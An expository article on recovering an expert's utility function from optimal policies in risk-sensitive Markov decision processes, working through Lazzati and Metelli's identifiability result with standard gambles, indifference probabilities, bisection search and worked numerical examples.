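# Recovering a utility function from optimal policies by building standard gambles into Markov decision processes

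## What the observer wants to recover, and why one environment is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer watches an expert, either a person or a program, assumes that the expert chooses well by its own standards, and works out which goals would make those choices the best available. Researchers usually write the goal as a reward, a number that the expert collects at each step, and assume that the expert maximises the expected total. People often do not maximise an expected total. For example, someone who takes €50 for sure over a 40 per cent chance of €150 gives up €10 of expected money to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

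Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, separate the reward, which describes the task, from the utility function, which describes how the expert weighs uncertain total rewards. The expert's choices reflect both, and an observer might know one and look for the other, or look for both at once. Lazzati and Metelli regard the joint problem as the most interesting and the hardest, but they work on the case in which the observer already knows the reward, which they call utility learning.

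Behaviour in a single environment generally fits many utility functions. But an observer can recover the utility function exactly if they can design the environments and see everything the expert would be content to do in each one. Lazzati and Metelli prove a precise version of this in Proposition 4.5.

### The decision process, its returns and its policies

The expert acts in a finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP), which models a sequence of choices whose consequences depend partly on chance. The MDP has a finite set of S states, a finite set of A actions, a horizon H (the number of stages in one episode), an initial state s₀, transition probabilities p and a reward function r. At stage h, the expert in state s picks an action a, collects the reward rₕ(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability pₕ(s′ | s, a). The subscript h indicates that the reward and transition probabilities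 for the same state and action can differ between stages.

The observer knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The current state and action alone determine each reward, so the expert knows it when acting. Chance can affect the total reward only through the next state, and so through the rewards of later stages.

The return of an episode is the undiscounted sum of its H rewards, a number between 0 and H. A policy has a return distribution, which gives the probability of each possible return under that policy. The number of possible returns is finite because an MDP with finitely many states, actions and stages has finitely many trajectories.

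A deterministic policy is a rule that assigns one action to every possible history, the record of states and actions so far. An expert who maximises the expected return always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and stage. An expert who cares about risk may need to consider the history too. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which a person reaches some state with either at least €1,000 or nothing, and must choose between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they already have the €1,000 and to take the sure €50 if they have nothing.

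One fixed utility function can produce both choices. Suppose the gamble pays €150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, and the person values a total of y euros at √y. Starting from nothing, the sure €50 is worth √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble 0.4 × √150 ≈ 4.90, so the person takes the €50. Starting from €1,000, the sure option is worth √1050 ≈ 32.40 and the gamble 0.4 × √1150 + 0.6 × √1000 ≈ 32.54, so the person gambles. The state and stage are the same in both cases; only the money already collected differs. Lazzati and Metelli use a theorem by Bäuerle and Rieder showing that an optimal action can be chosen from the state, the stage and this running total alone.

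A utility function U assigns a value to each return between 0 and H. Lazzati and Metelli require it to be continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. If η(y) is the probability that a policy ends with return y, the expected utility of that policy is

J = Σ η(y) U(y), summed over the possible returns y.

A risk-sensitive MDP is an MDP in which the expert ranks policies by this number instead of by the expected return. The full optimal set consists of all deterministic policies that reach the highest possible J. Including ties is important because an observer who sees only one policy cannot tell when another first action would have done as well. When two first actions are equally good, the full optimal set contains policies that start with each.

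### Expected utility and the standard gamble

Each policy gives the expert a lottery, which is a set of prizes with a probability for each. Here the prizes are returns, so Lazzati and Metelli justify their model with the theory of choice among lotteries that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page of an online economics handbook, describes that theory as axiomatic, meaning that it derives the utility function from assumptions about a person's preferences. In the usual modern form, the person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. Mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third does not reverse the preference between them. If one lottery lies strictly between a worse and a better one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. A person whose preferences meet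 these conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some function U of the prize.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from a person's preferences over lotteries and deduced from them what the person thinks of the outcomes. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern*, an entry in an online history of economic thought, contrasts this with Bernoulli's older account, in which people get utility from the outcome itself. An observer who sees choices and wants to recover U has to reason in the same order as von Neumann and Morgenstern.

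The simplest device for this is the standard gamble. Take three prizes l < x < h. The person chooses between x for sure and a gamble that pays h with probability q and l otherwise; the notation (x; l, h) is a convenient shorthand. At q = 0 the sure prize is better, at q = 1 the gamble is better, and at exactly one value in between the person is indifferent. At this indifference probability

U(x) = q U(h) + (1 − q) U(l), and therefore q = (U(x) − U(l)) / (U(h) − U(l)).

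So q measures how far U(x) is from U(l), as a fraction of the distance from U(l) to U(h). If x is nearly as good as h, only a gamble nearly certain to yield h will match it.

Wakker (2013), in *Numbered Figures for Prospect Theory for Risk and Ambiguity*, reproduces a money example from his 2010 textbook on decision theory. A person finds 30 dollars for sure as good as a 0.40 chance of 100 dollars and nothing otherwise, and finds 70 dollars for sure as good as a 0.80 chance of the same prize. With U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 1, these answers give U(30) = 0.4 and U(70) = 0.8. A longer series in the same collection uses the same stakes with sure amounts of 1, 9, 25, 49 and 81 dollars, and the indifference probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For a person who maximises expected utility, these answers lie on the curve U(y) = √y / 10.

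The prizes can be things other than money. Wakker also applies the method to a patient with cancer of the larynx, for whom the sure outcome is artificial speech and the gamble is between a normal voice and death.

### Fixing the scale

The values 0 and 1 at the two ends of Wakker's example were a free choice, and the freedom is easy to describe exactly. Replace U by V = aU + b, with a positive. The expected value of V is then a times the expected value of U, plus b, so every ranking of lotteries stays as it was. No other replacement has this property. If U and V rank all lotteries over returns alike, they must agree on the indifference probability of the gamble (x; 0, H) for every x between 0 and H, which means

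(V(x) − V(0)) / (V(H) − V(0)) = (U(x) − U(0)) / (U(H) − U(0)),

and this makes V a rising straight-line function of U. Mathematicians call such a replacement a positive affine change. Choices among lotteries thus leave two numbers open, a zero and a unit, in the way that physics leaves open whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Lazzati and Metelli fix both the shift and the scale of U by requiring U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. This loses no generality, because any continuous and strictly increasing function W on the interval from 0 to H satisfies both conditions after rescaling to H (W(y) − W(0)) / (W(H) − W(0)). With H = 2, for example, √y becomes √(2y). Without some such convention, no single utility function could be recovered. By contrast, squaring U and rescaling the result keeps the order of sure returns but changes which gambles the expert accepts, so the new function describes an expert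 with different risk preferences.

The convention also means that a linear U must be U(y) = y. An expert with this utility function is risk-neutral and maximises the expected return. If U is concave, its graph bends downwards, and the utility of the average return is at least as high as the average of the utilities. Such an expert is risk-averse and never prefers a gamble to receiving its mean for sure. The person in Wakker's example behaves this way, preferring any sure amount above 30 dollars to a 0.40 chance of 100 dollars, which is worth 40 dollars on average. If U is convex, its graph bends upwards, and the expert is risk-seeking and accepts more variance for a chance at high returns. A utility function can also be concave over one range of returns and convex over another.

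### What one environment leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli show how little a single environment may reveal with an example in two stages, so that returns run from 0 to 2. In the initial state action a₁ pays 1 and action a₂ pays 0.5. The second stage then adds an amount that depends on chance, with these totals:

| Return | Probability under a₁ | Probability under a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
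| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 1.35 | 1.40 |

The observer sees the expert choose a₁. If the expert maximises expected utility, then

0.1 U(2) + 0.5 U(1.5) + 0.4 U(1) ≥ 0.8 U(1.5) + 0.2 U(1).

Since U(2) = 2, the inequality reduces to 0.2 + 0.2 U(1) ≥ 0.3 U(1.5), or

U(1.5) ≤ (2/3)(1 + U(1)).

This comparison contains a standard gamble. Both actions give the return 1.5 with probability at least 0.5 and the return 1 with probability at least 0.2, and these shared parts cancel. This leaves a₁ with probability 0.1 on the return 2 and 0.2 on the return 1, and a₂ with probability 0.3 on the return 1.5. We divide these probabilities by 0.3 so that they sum to 1 for each action. The expert's choice of a₁ then shows that a one-in-three chance of 2, with 1 otherwise, is at least as good to the expert as 1.5 for sure. The expert's indifference probability for the gamble (1.5;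 1, 2) is therefore at most 1/3.

That gamble pays 4/3 on average, less than the sure 1.5, so no risk-averse or risk-neutral expert would take it. If U is concave, then U(1.5) ≥ 1 + U(1)/2, because 1.5 is the midpoint of 1 and 2 and U(2) = 2. Combined with the inequality from the observed choice, this gives 1 + U(1)/2 ≤ 2/3 + (2/3) U(1), so U(1) ≥ 2. This is impossible because U(1) must be less than U(2). One observed action therefore rules out every concave utility function, including the linear one.

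It also excludes some convex ones. The last function in the table below joins the points (0, 0), (0.5, 1.2), (1, 1.5), (1.5, 1.6) and (2, 2) with straight lines.

| Utility function | U(1) | U(1.5) | Highest U(1.5) that allows a₁ | Is a₁ optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2y), concave | 1.414 | 1.732 | 1.609 | No |
| y, linear | 1 | 1.5 | 1.333 | No |
| y²/2, convex | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1 | No |
| y³/4, convex | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.833 | No, narrowly |
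| y⁴/8, convex | 0.125 | 0.633 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Broken line, neither | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.667 | Yes |

The compatible utilities are the functions under which the observed policy is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli call this collection the feasible set. We can see its size here by plotting U(1) on one axis and U(1.5) on the other. Because U must rise strictly from 0 to 2, the pair lies in a triangle of area 2. The expert's choice confines it to a smaller triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2/3) and (2, 2), which has area 2/3. The observation therefore removes two thirds of the area, though area is not probability, and U(1) may still lie anywhere between 0 and 2. At returns that this environment never produces, such as 0.5 or 1.2, the observer knows only that U is continuous and increasing.

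The remaining ambiguity matters because the last two experts in the table, who behaved identically in the original example, can act differently in another environment. In a second two-stage MDP, they choose between a sure return of 1 and an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5. Under y⁴/8 the sure return is worth 0.125 and the gamble about 0.32, so that expert gambles. Under the broken line the sure return is worth 1.5 and the gamble 1.4, so that expert takes the sure return. An observer who had picked the wrong one of these two functions would predict the wrong action. Lazzati and Metelli prove several general results of this kind.

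Seeing the full optimal set in the original example, instead of one policy, would help only somewhat. If every optimal policy starts with a₁, the inequality becomes strict, which hardly changes the region. If some start with a₁ and others with a₂, the expert is indifferent, and the inequality becomes the equation U(1.5) = (2/3)(1 + U(1)). This reduces the region to a line, which is a large gain, but one equation still doesn't determine the two unknown values.

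### Why chance is necessary

The modest information in this example comes entirely from the randomness of the second stage. If every action leads to a known next state, each deterministic policy produces a single trajectory with return g, and its expected utility is U(g). Since U is strictly increasing, the trajectory with the highest return also has the highest utility. Randomising between policies cannot beat the best of them, because it only averages their expected utilities. Lazzati and Metelli conclude in Proposition 3.2 that when transitions are deterministic, the policies that maximise expected utility are exactly those that maximise expected return.

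So all admissible utility functions have the same full optimal set in such an environment. If a₁ leads to a return of 1.5 and a₂ to a return of 1, a cautious expert and a reckless one both take a₁, and the observer cannot tell them apart. Neither a longer horizon nor a large collection of deterministic environments helps, because every admissible function is still compatible with the optimal policies in each environment.

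Some random environments are just as uninformative. Suppose one action gives a return of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the other gives 1 or 1.5 with equal probability. The first action has higher expected utility under every increasing utility function. To learn about U, the observer needs a choice in which the action with the higher possible return also carries a greater risk of a low one. A standard gamble offers such a choice, and the observer can adjust the trade-off in small steps by changing its probability q.

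### Many environments, one utility function

Work on unknown rewards has run into the same obstacle. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. (Utility learning rules out this trivial answer by requiring U to be strictly increasing.) They also find that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, which determine how much less the agent values later rewards.

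The agent that Cao and his co-authors study maximises an entropy-regularised objective, which adds a bonus for randomising, so it plays every action with positive probability. Those probabilities vary smoothly with the reward, so the agent's behaviour already contains numerical information. Lazzati and Metelli's expert instead takes a best action, from which the observer learns only that this action is at least as good as the alternative, not by how much. Any exact number in the recovered utility therefore has to come from the design of the environments.

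Lazzati and Metelli therefore let the same expert, with the same utility function U, act in many MDPs. The observer keeps only the utility functions compatible with the expert's behaviour in all of them, which form the intersection of the feasible sets for the individual MDPs. This intersection always contains U, and the remaining question is whether it contains any other function.

Their Proposition 4.5 answers this for the most generous case, where the observer receives the full optimal set of the risk-sensitive MDP for every possible choice of initial state, transition probabilities and reward. The state space, action space and horizon stay fixed, with at least three states (S ≥ 3), two actions (A ≥ 2) and two stages (H ≥ 2). The observer can then uniquely identify any expert utility U that is continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.

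The states, the actions, the horizon and the expert's utility stay fixed, while the observer varies everything else. The hypothesis is strong because the observer has infinitely many environments and, in each, every optimal deterministic policy, whereas the observer in the two-stage example had one environment and one action. But the conclusion covers U at every return between 0 and H, not only at 1 and 1.5, and it does not require the expert to be consistently risk-averse or consistently risk-seeking.

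The proof uses environments in which the expert first chooses between a sure return and a gamble, with the gamble's probability varied until the full optimal set contains both choices. Three such gambles with overlapping returns determine U(1), and one more gamble for each remaining return determines that return's utility.

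## Finding the indifference probability from the expert's policies

Lazzati and Metelli build each standard gamble into an environment where only the expert's first action matters. After that action, the process follows a path, which is a fixed sequence of states and rewards, until the episode ends. The expert's later actions don't change the path. Action a₁ always leads to a path with total return x. Action a₂ leads to a path with return h with probability q, and otherwise to a path with return l, where l < x < h. If the expert has more than two actions, the extra ones have the same effect as a₁.

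In a two-stage version of the gamble (1.5; 1, 2), both actions can give an immediate reward of 1. The second stage then adds 0.5 after a₁, while after a₂ it adds 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The observer varies q across environments and keeps the rewards fixed.

### Exactly one value of q gives a tie

Subtracting U(x), the expected utility of a₁, from the expected utility of a₂ gives the advantage of gambling,

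D(q) = q (U(h) − U(l)) − (U(x) − U(l)).

As q varies, D(q) follows a straight line. Its slope is U(h) − U(l), which is positive because U is strictly increasing. At q = 0 the advantage is U(l) − U(x), which is negative, and at q = 1 it is U(h) − U(x), which is positive. A rising straight line that starts below zero and ends above it crosses zero exactly once, at the indifference probability already given for the standard gamble:

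q* = (U(x) − U(l)) / (U(h) − U(l)).

Strict monotonicity also makes the numerator positive and smaller than the denominator, so q* lies strictly between 0 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli argue only that such a value exists, because U(x) lies between U(l) and U(h) and must therefore be a weighted average of them. The straight line also shows that this value is unique. The argument uses only three values of U, so it does not require U to be continuous.

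The six experts who faced the two-stage example earlier have these indifference probabilities for the gamble (1.5; 1, 2):

| Utility function | q* |
|---|---|
| √(2y) | 0.543 |
| y | 0.500 |
| y²/2 | 0.417 |
| y³/4 | 0.339 |
| y⁴/8 | 0.271 |
| Broken line | 0.200 |

The earlier example amounted to this same gamble at q = 1/3, which is why only the last two experts took the risk. An observer who can change q can also distinguish those two, because at q = 0.25 the broken-line expert still gambles while the expert with utility y⁴/8 takes the sure 1.5.

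### The full optimal set on either side of q*

The smallest case that Proposition 4.5 allows has three states, two actions and two stages. The three paths must reach three different states at the second stage, so the initial state must also be one of them. This is possible because rewards and transitions can depend on the stage.

A Markovian policy chooses an action based only on the current state and stage. It specifies one action for the first stage and one for each of the three second-stage states, so with two actions there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. Letting the expert also use the history adds no policies, because the first action can be inferred from the second-stage state.

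The second-stage choices have no effect on the return. If q is below q*, only the 8 policies that start with a₁ are optimal. If q is above q*, only the 8 that start with a₂ are optimal. At q*, all 16 are optimal.

### One optimal policy per environment would also do

The observer could find q* even if the expert showed only one optimal policy in each environment, however the expert broke ties. Every optimal policy starts with a₁ when q is below q* and with a₂ when q is above it, so tie-breaking can affect the first action only at q*. The observer therefore sees the first action switch from a₁ to a₂ at q*, whichever action the expert plays there.

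The same argument applies to two candidate utility functions, U and V, with indifference probabilities of, say, 0.4 and 0.5. At q = 0.45, every optimal policy under U starts with a₂ and every optimal policy under V starts with a₁, so a single observed policy eliminates one of the candidates. The rest of the proof uses the expert's behaviour only to obtain indifference probabilities, so Proposition 4.5 still holds under the weaker assumption that the observer receives one arbitrary optimal policy for each environment.

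Seeing the full optimal set does help within a single environment, because a tie gives an equation for q*, whereas a single policy gives only an inequality. Any finite number of these inequalities leaves an interval of possible values, so the observer recovers q* only in the limit. The continuum of environments identifies q*, and the full optimal set lets the observer confirm it in one of them.

Missing ties can be a bigger problem when the observer has just one environment, because there are no neighbouring values of q from which to infer them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if an expert's observed behaviour may leave out some optimal actions, an observer who does not know the reward cannot in general work out even which policies are optimal under it.

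The argument for a single policy also depends on U being strictly increasing. If U were flat from l to h, a₁ and a₂ would tie at every q. The expert could then switch from a₁ to a₂ at 0.543, as someone with utility √(2y) would, or at any other q. Full optimal sets would reveal the flat utility, because all 16 policies would be optimal at every q. Similarly, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that when the reward is unknown, no series of single observed policies can rule out constant rewards.

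In practice, the observer will rarely see a tie without looking for one. If the observer draws q uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of hitting q* is zero. A fine grid of round numbers may not help either. For the expert with utility √(2y),

q* = √3 + √6/2 − √2 − 1 ≈ 0.5426,

which is irrational. This expert is never indifferent at a value of q that the observer can write as a fraction. At each such value the full optimal set contains 8 policies with the same first action, and seeing all 8 is no more informative than seeing one.

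### Experts who randomise

An indifferent expert may also choose at random. A mixture of optimal policies is optimal, since its expected utility is an average of equal numbers. Suppose the expert plays a₁ with probability 0.7 and a₂ with probability 0.3 at q*. An expert who maximises expected utility never gives positive probability to an inferior action, so the observer can conclude that there is a tie. But the expert may also play a₁ every time, as would an expert who strictly prefers the sure return. A mixture therefore reveals the full optimal set only if it gives every optimal action a positive probability.

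*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls policies of this kind "maximally supportive". It proves that, in a given environment with an unknown reward, one maximally supportive optimal policy leaves open exactly the same rewards as the set of all optimal policies. This holds because each can be rebuilt from the other. The policy provides a list of optimal actions for each state, and choosing one action from each list, in every possible way, produces all the deterministic optimal policies. Conversely, the observer can recover the lists by collecting the actions that the optimal policies use in each state.

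The theorem concerns agents who maximise expected discounted return, for whom only the current state matters. For a risk-sensitive expert, the lists must cover each combination of state, stage and reward collected so far. Lazzati and Metelli's gambles need only the list for the first stage, because later actions do not affect the return.

Skalse and Abate keep only the set of optimal actions and discard how often the expert plays each one, since they see no reason why the way an expert breaks ties should reflect the reward. A 0.7 to 0.3 split between two optimal actions therefore means the same as a 0.99 to 0.01 split, which would not be true for the entropy-regularised agents that Cao and colleagues study.

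An observer who watches episodes instead of receiving the policy itself can still miss a tie if the expert splits its choices very unevenly. If the expert plays a₂ with probability 0.01 in each episode, the probability that a₂ never appears in 100 independent episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Missing the tie would not prevent the observer from finding q*, because the expert's behaviour on either side of q* is unaffected.

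### Searching by bisection

No observer can try every q, but a short search will find q* to any desired accuracy. The observer starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and offers the gamble at its midpoint. If the expert takes the sure return, q* is at least as large as the value tried, and the observer keeps the upper half of the interval. If the expert gambles, the observer keeps the lower half. The observer then repeats the step on the half that remains. For the gamble (1.5; 1, 2) and the expert with utility √(2y), the first ten choices are as follows:

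| Choice | q tried | Expert takes | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Sure return | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| 5 | 0.5313 | Sure return | 0.5313 to 0.5625 |
| 6 | 0.5469 | Gamble | 0.5313 to 0.5469 |
| 7 | 0.5391 | Sure return | 0.5391 to 0.5469 |
| 8 | 0.5430 | Gamble | 0.5391 to 0.5430 |
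| 9 | 0.5410 | Sure return | 0.5410 to 0.5430 |
| 10 | 0.5420 | Sure return | 0.5420 to 0.5430 |

Each choice halves the interval, so k choices locate q* within an interval of width 2⁻ᵏ. Ten choices narrow the width to about 0.001, and twenty to about 0.000001. No method that relies on k choices between two actions can guarantee a shorter interval, because k such choices have at most 2ᵏ possible patterns. But bisection requires the observer to see each choice before designing the next environment. An observer who must fix all the environments in advance needs 1,023 evenly spaced values of q to match ten steps of bisection.

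Knowing something about the expert can shorten the search. If the expert is risk-averse, q* cannot be lower than (x − l) / (h − l), the probability at which the gamble's average return equals x. For (1.5; 1, 2) this bound is 0.5, so the observer can skip the first choice.

The search needs only one optimal policy from each environment. If the observer tries q*, either action leaves q* at one end of the remaining interval, and the search continues correctly. With a risk-neutral expert this happens at the first step, because q* is 0.5. An observer who receives the full set of optimal policies sees the tie and can stop. If the observer instead receives a single policy that starts with a₁, the remaining interval is 0.5 to 1, and the expert gambles in every later environment. After ten choices the interval runs from 0.5 to about 0.501. It keeps shrinking towards 0.5, but the observer is never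 certain of the exact value.

Amin and Singh use the same search to recover an unknown reward that depends on the state. They assume an observer can choose any transition probabilities over a fixed set of d states and sees one optimal policy in each environment. The observer first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards by running a knockout tournament for each. In each match, the agent can either stay in one state forever or move to the other. One environment can hold up to d/2 matches, so each tournament needs about log₂ d environments.

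Every other state then becomes the sure outcome of a standard gamble. In each one, the agent can stay permanently or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise, so α corresponds to 1 − q. Since a policy specifies an action for every state, one environment advances the search for all d − 2 remaining states together. Amin and Singh show that, once the zero and the unit are fixed, the number of environments needed to find every reward within ε grows only as log(d/ε). Lazzati and Metelli's environments contain one gamble each, so an observer using them must run a separate search for each gamble.

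Bisection assumes the expert never makes a mistake. One wrong choice makes the observer keep the wrong half of the interval, so the observer needs a different procedure when the expert's choices are noisy.

### Varying the sure return instead

An observer who controls the rewards can also keep q fixed and change the sure return until the expert is indifferent. The sure return at that point is the certainty equivalent of the gamble. Calling it c, we have

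U(c) = q U(h) + (1 − q) U(l).

An expert with utility √(2y) has an average utility of about 1.707 from an even chance of a return of 1 or 2. A sure return of c ≈ 1.457 gives this expert the same utility, while a risk-neutral expert would be indifferent at 1.5. The first expert gambles when the sure return is below c and takes the sure return when it is above c, so bisection can find c here too. Ten choices locate c within about a thousandth of the distance from the low return l to the high return h.

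This version requires U to be continuous, which the search over q did not. If U jumped from below the gamble's expected utility to above it, no sure return would match the gamble exactly. Continuity guarantees that c exists, and strict monotonicity makes it unique.

The observer can vary q to find where U(x) lies between U(l) and U(h) for a chosen return x, or vary the sure return to find which return has a chosen utility. With q = 1/2, c has a utility halfway between those of l and h, and the observer can repeat the procedure between l and c and between c and h. For the expert with utility √(2y), this gives returns of about 1.218, 1.457 and 1.718, which divide the rise in utility between returns of 1 and 2 into four equal steps. An observer who can arrange only even chances can therefore draw the whole curve by adding more points.

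The certainty equivalent is less suitable where U is steep, because a small error in the return becomes a large error in utility. For example, √(2y) rises by 0.045 as the return y goes from 0 to 0.001. But an error of 0.001 in q shifts the estimate of U(x) by at most 0.001 of the distance between U(l) and U(h).

Amin and Singh's observer has to vary the probability, because the sure outcomes in their setting are a finite number of states with fixed, unknown rewards, and the observer cannot raise or lower them gradually. Lazzati and Metelli's observer sets the rewards, so it could vary either the sure outcome or the probability. They vary the probability, q, because their proof requires the utility of particular returns, starting with 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

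## Linking the gambles into a complete utility function

Recovering U would be simple if the observer could offer the gamble (G; 0, H) for every return G. Since U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H, the indifference probability q would give U(G) = qH, and a mistake at one return would not affect the other values. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, call this the probability-equivalent method.

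Lazzati and Metelli's observer cannot work this way, because both outcomes of a gamble follow the same first action and so share its reward. That reward would have to be 0 for a return of 0 and 1 for a return of H. Only the later rewards can differ, and they add up to at most H − 1, so the returns of the two outcomes can differ by at most H − 1, or 1 in a two-stage process.

### Three gambles and three equations

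Lazzati and Metelli cover the range from 0 to H with three overlapping gambles, which we can call upper, middle and lower. The rewards in this table are one way to produce the returns they need:

| Gamble | Reward for the first action | Later rewards after a₁ | Later rewards after a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper: (1.5; 1, H) | 1 | 0.5 | H − 1 with probability q, otherwise 0 |
| Middle: (1; 0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 with probability q, otherwise 0 |
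| Lower: (0.5; 0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 with probability q, otherwise 0 |

Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the indifference probabilities of the upper, middle and lower gambles. They give three equations:

U(1.5) = q₁H + (1 − q₁) U(1)

U(1) = q₂ U(1.5) + (1 − q₂) U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃ U(1).

The unknowns are U(0.5), U(1) and U(1.5), and the equations are linear in them. Lazzati and Metelli note that the system yields U(1) but don't write out the solution. To find it, we replace U(1.5) and U(0.5) in the middle equation:

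U(1) = q₂ [q₁H + (1 − q₁) U(1)] + (1 − q₂) q₃ U(1).

Collecting the terms in U(1) on the left leaves it multiplied by 1 − q₂(1 − q₁) − (1 − q₂)q₃, which equals q₁q₂ + (1 − q₂)(1 − q₃). So

U(1) = H q₁q₂ / [q₁q₂ + (1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)].

All three probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the denominator is positive and the system has exactly one solution. The upper and lower equations then give U(1.5) and U(0.5). The same result has a shorter form that will be useful later:

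U(1) / (H − U(1)) = q₁q₂ / [(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)].

Each side of this equation is a ratio. The left side divides the utility gained between returns of 0 and 1 by the utility gained between returns of 1 and H.

### Comparing neighbouring steps

The calculation does not require algebra. The returns 0.5, 1 and 1.5 divide the increase from U(0) to U(H) into four steps, and each gamble compares two neighbouring steps. In the lower gamble, for instance, q₃ is the first step divided by the sum of the first two, so the second step is (1 − q₃)/q₃ times the first.

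For the broken-line expert from the two-stage example, the observer finds q₃ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.75 and q₁ = 0.2. If the first step has size s, the lower gamble makes the second step s/4. The middle gamble makes the third step a third of the second, or s/12, and the upper gamble makes the last step four times the third, or s/3. The four steps add up to (5/3)s, which must equal H = 2, so s = 1.2. This gives the correct values U(0.5) = 1.2, U(1) = 1.5 and U(1.5) = 1.6.

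All six experts from that example have these readings at H = 2:

| Utility function | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | U(1) from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2y) | 0.543 | 0.566 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| y | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| y²/2 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| y³/4 | 0.339 | 0.269 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| y⁴/8 | 0.271 | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Broken line | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 1.5 |

The last two experts both chose a₁ in the original environment, where that one observed action was consistent with any U(1) between 0 and 2. With the chain of gambles, their values of U(1) are found to be 0.125 and 1.5.

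For the expert with utility √(2y), the readings rounded to three decimals give

U(1) = 2 × 0.543 × 0.566 / (0.543 × 0.566 + 0.434 × 0.293) ≈ 1.4147,

which is within 0.0005 of the true value √2 ≈ 1.4142. The lower equation then gives U(0.5) ≈ 1.000 and the upper one U(1.5) ≈ 1.732, in agreement with √1 and √3.

The middle gamble is indispensable because it is the only one of the three whose outcomes lie on both sides of 1. Suppose U consists of two straight pieces that meet at a return of 1. Every such expert has q₁ = q₃ = 0.5 at H = 2, whatever the height of the meeting point. The middle gamble separates them, since here the formula reduces to U(1) = 2q₂. An expert with U(1) = 0.5 is indifferent at q₂ = 0.25, and an expert with U(1) = 1.5 at q₂ = 0.75. (When H is at least 3, a gamble can stretch far enough across 1 to allow a shorter chain.)

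### Filling in the remaining returns

With U(1) in hand, each remaining return needs one more gamble. For a return G between 1 and H, Lazzati and Metelli use (G; 1, H), and the indifference probability q gives

U(G) = qH + (1 − q) U(1).

For G between 0 and 1 they use (G; 0, 1), which gives U(G) = q U(1).

The expert with utility √(2y) is indifferent in the gamble (0.25; 0, 1) at exactly q = 0.5, because √0.25 = 0.5. So U(0.25) = 0.5 × 1.4142 ≈ 0.707. In the gamble (1.75; 1, 2), the expert is indifferent at q ≈ 0.7795, so U(1.75) ≈ 0.7795 × 2 + 0.2205 × 1.4142 ≈ 1.871. Both results match the true values, √0.5 and √3.5, to three decimal places.

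These gambles do not depend on one another. The ones below 1 give U between 0 and 1 as a fraction of U(1), and the ones above 1 give the rise in U above U(1) as a fraction of U(H) − U(1). The observer could run all of them before the middle gamble and would then know the shape of both parts of the curve, but not U(1), the height at which they join. The chain supplies that value.

### What a finite grid leaves open

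The proof of Proposition 4.5 determines U at every return between 0 and H, which takes infinitely many gambles. An observer with limited time can measure U only on a grid of returns and has to bound it between grid points. Monotonicity gives the simplest bound, because U at any return lies between its values at the two neighbouring grid points.

How tightly this bounds U depends on how steep U is. On a grid with spacing 0.25, the expert with utility √(2y) has U(1.75) ≈ 1.871 and U(2) = 2, so the observer knows U(1.9) to within 0.13. But U(0) = 0 and U(0.25) ≈ 0.707, so U(0.1) could be anywhere between 0 and 0.707. If the observer assumes the expert is risk-averse, U must lie above the straight line joining neighbouring points and below the extension of the line joining the next pair. This narrows U(0.1), whose true value is 0.447, to between 0.283 and 0.531.

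Continuity guarantees that the largest step in U between neighboring grid points shrinks to zero as the observer refines the grid everywhere. It gives no bound for a particular grid, however, because a continuous function can rise arbitrarily sharply between two points. To bound the step in advance, the observer needs a limit on the slope. A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two returns differ by at most L times the distance between the returns. In their algorithms for finite data, Lazzati and Metelli store U as values on an evenly spaced grid and assume that U is L-Lipschitz.

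Suppose two neighbouring grid returns are w apart, U rises by s between them, and the observer joins the points with a straight line. The true curve is furthest from the line if it climbs at the maximum slope L and then levels off, or stays flat and then climbs at L. The largest gap is s(1 − s/(Lw)), which is at most Lw/4, reached when s = Lw/2. With H = 2 and L = 2, a spacing of 0.02 keeps this error to at most 0.01.

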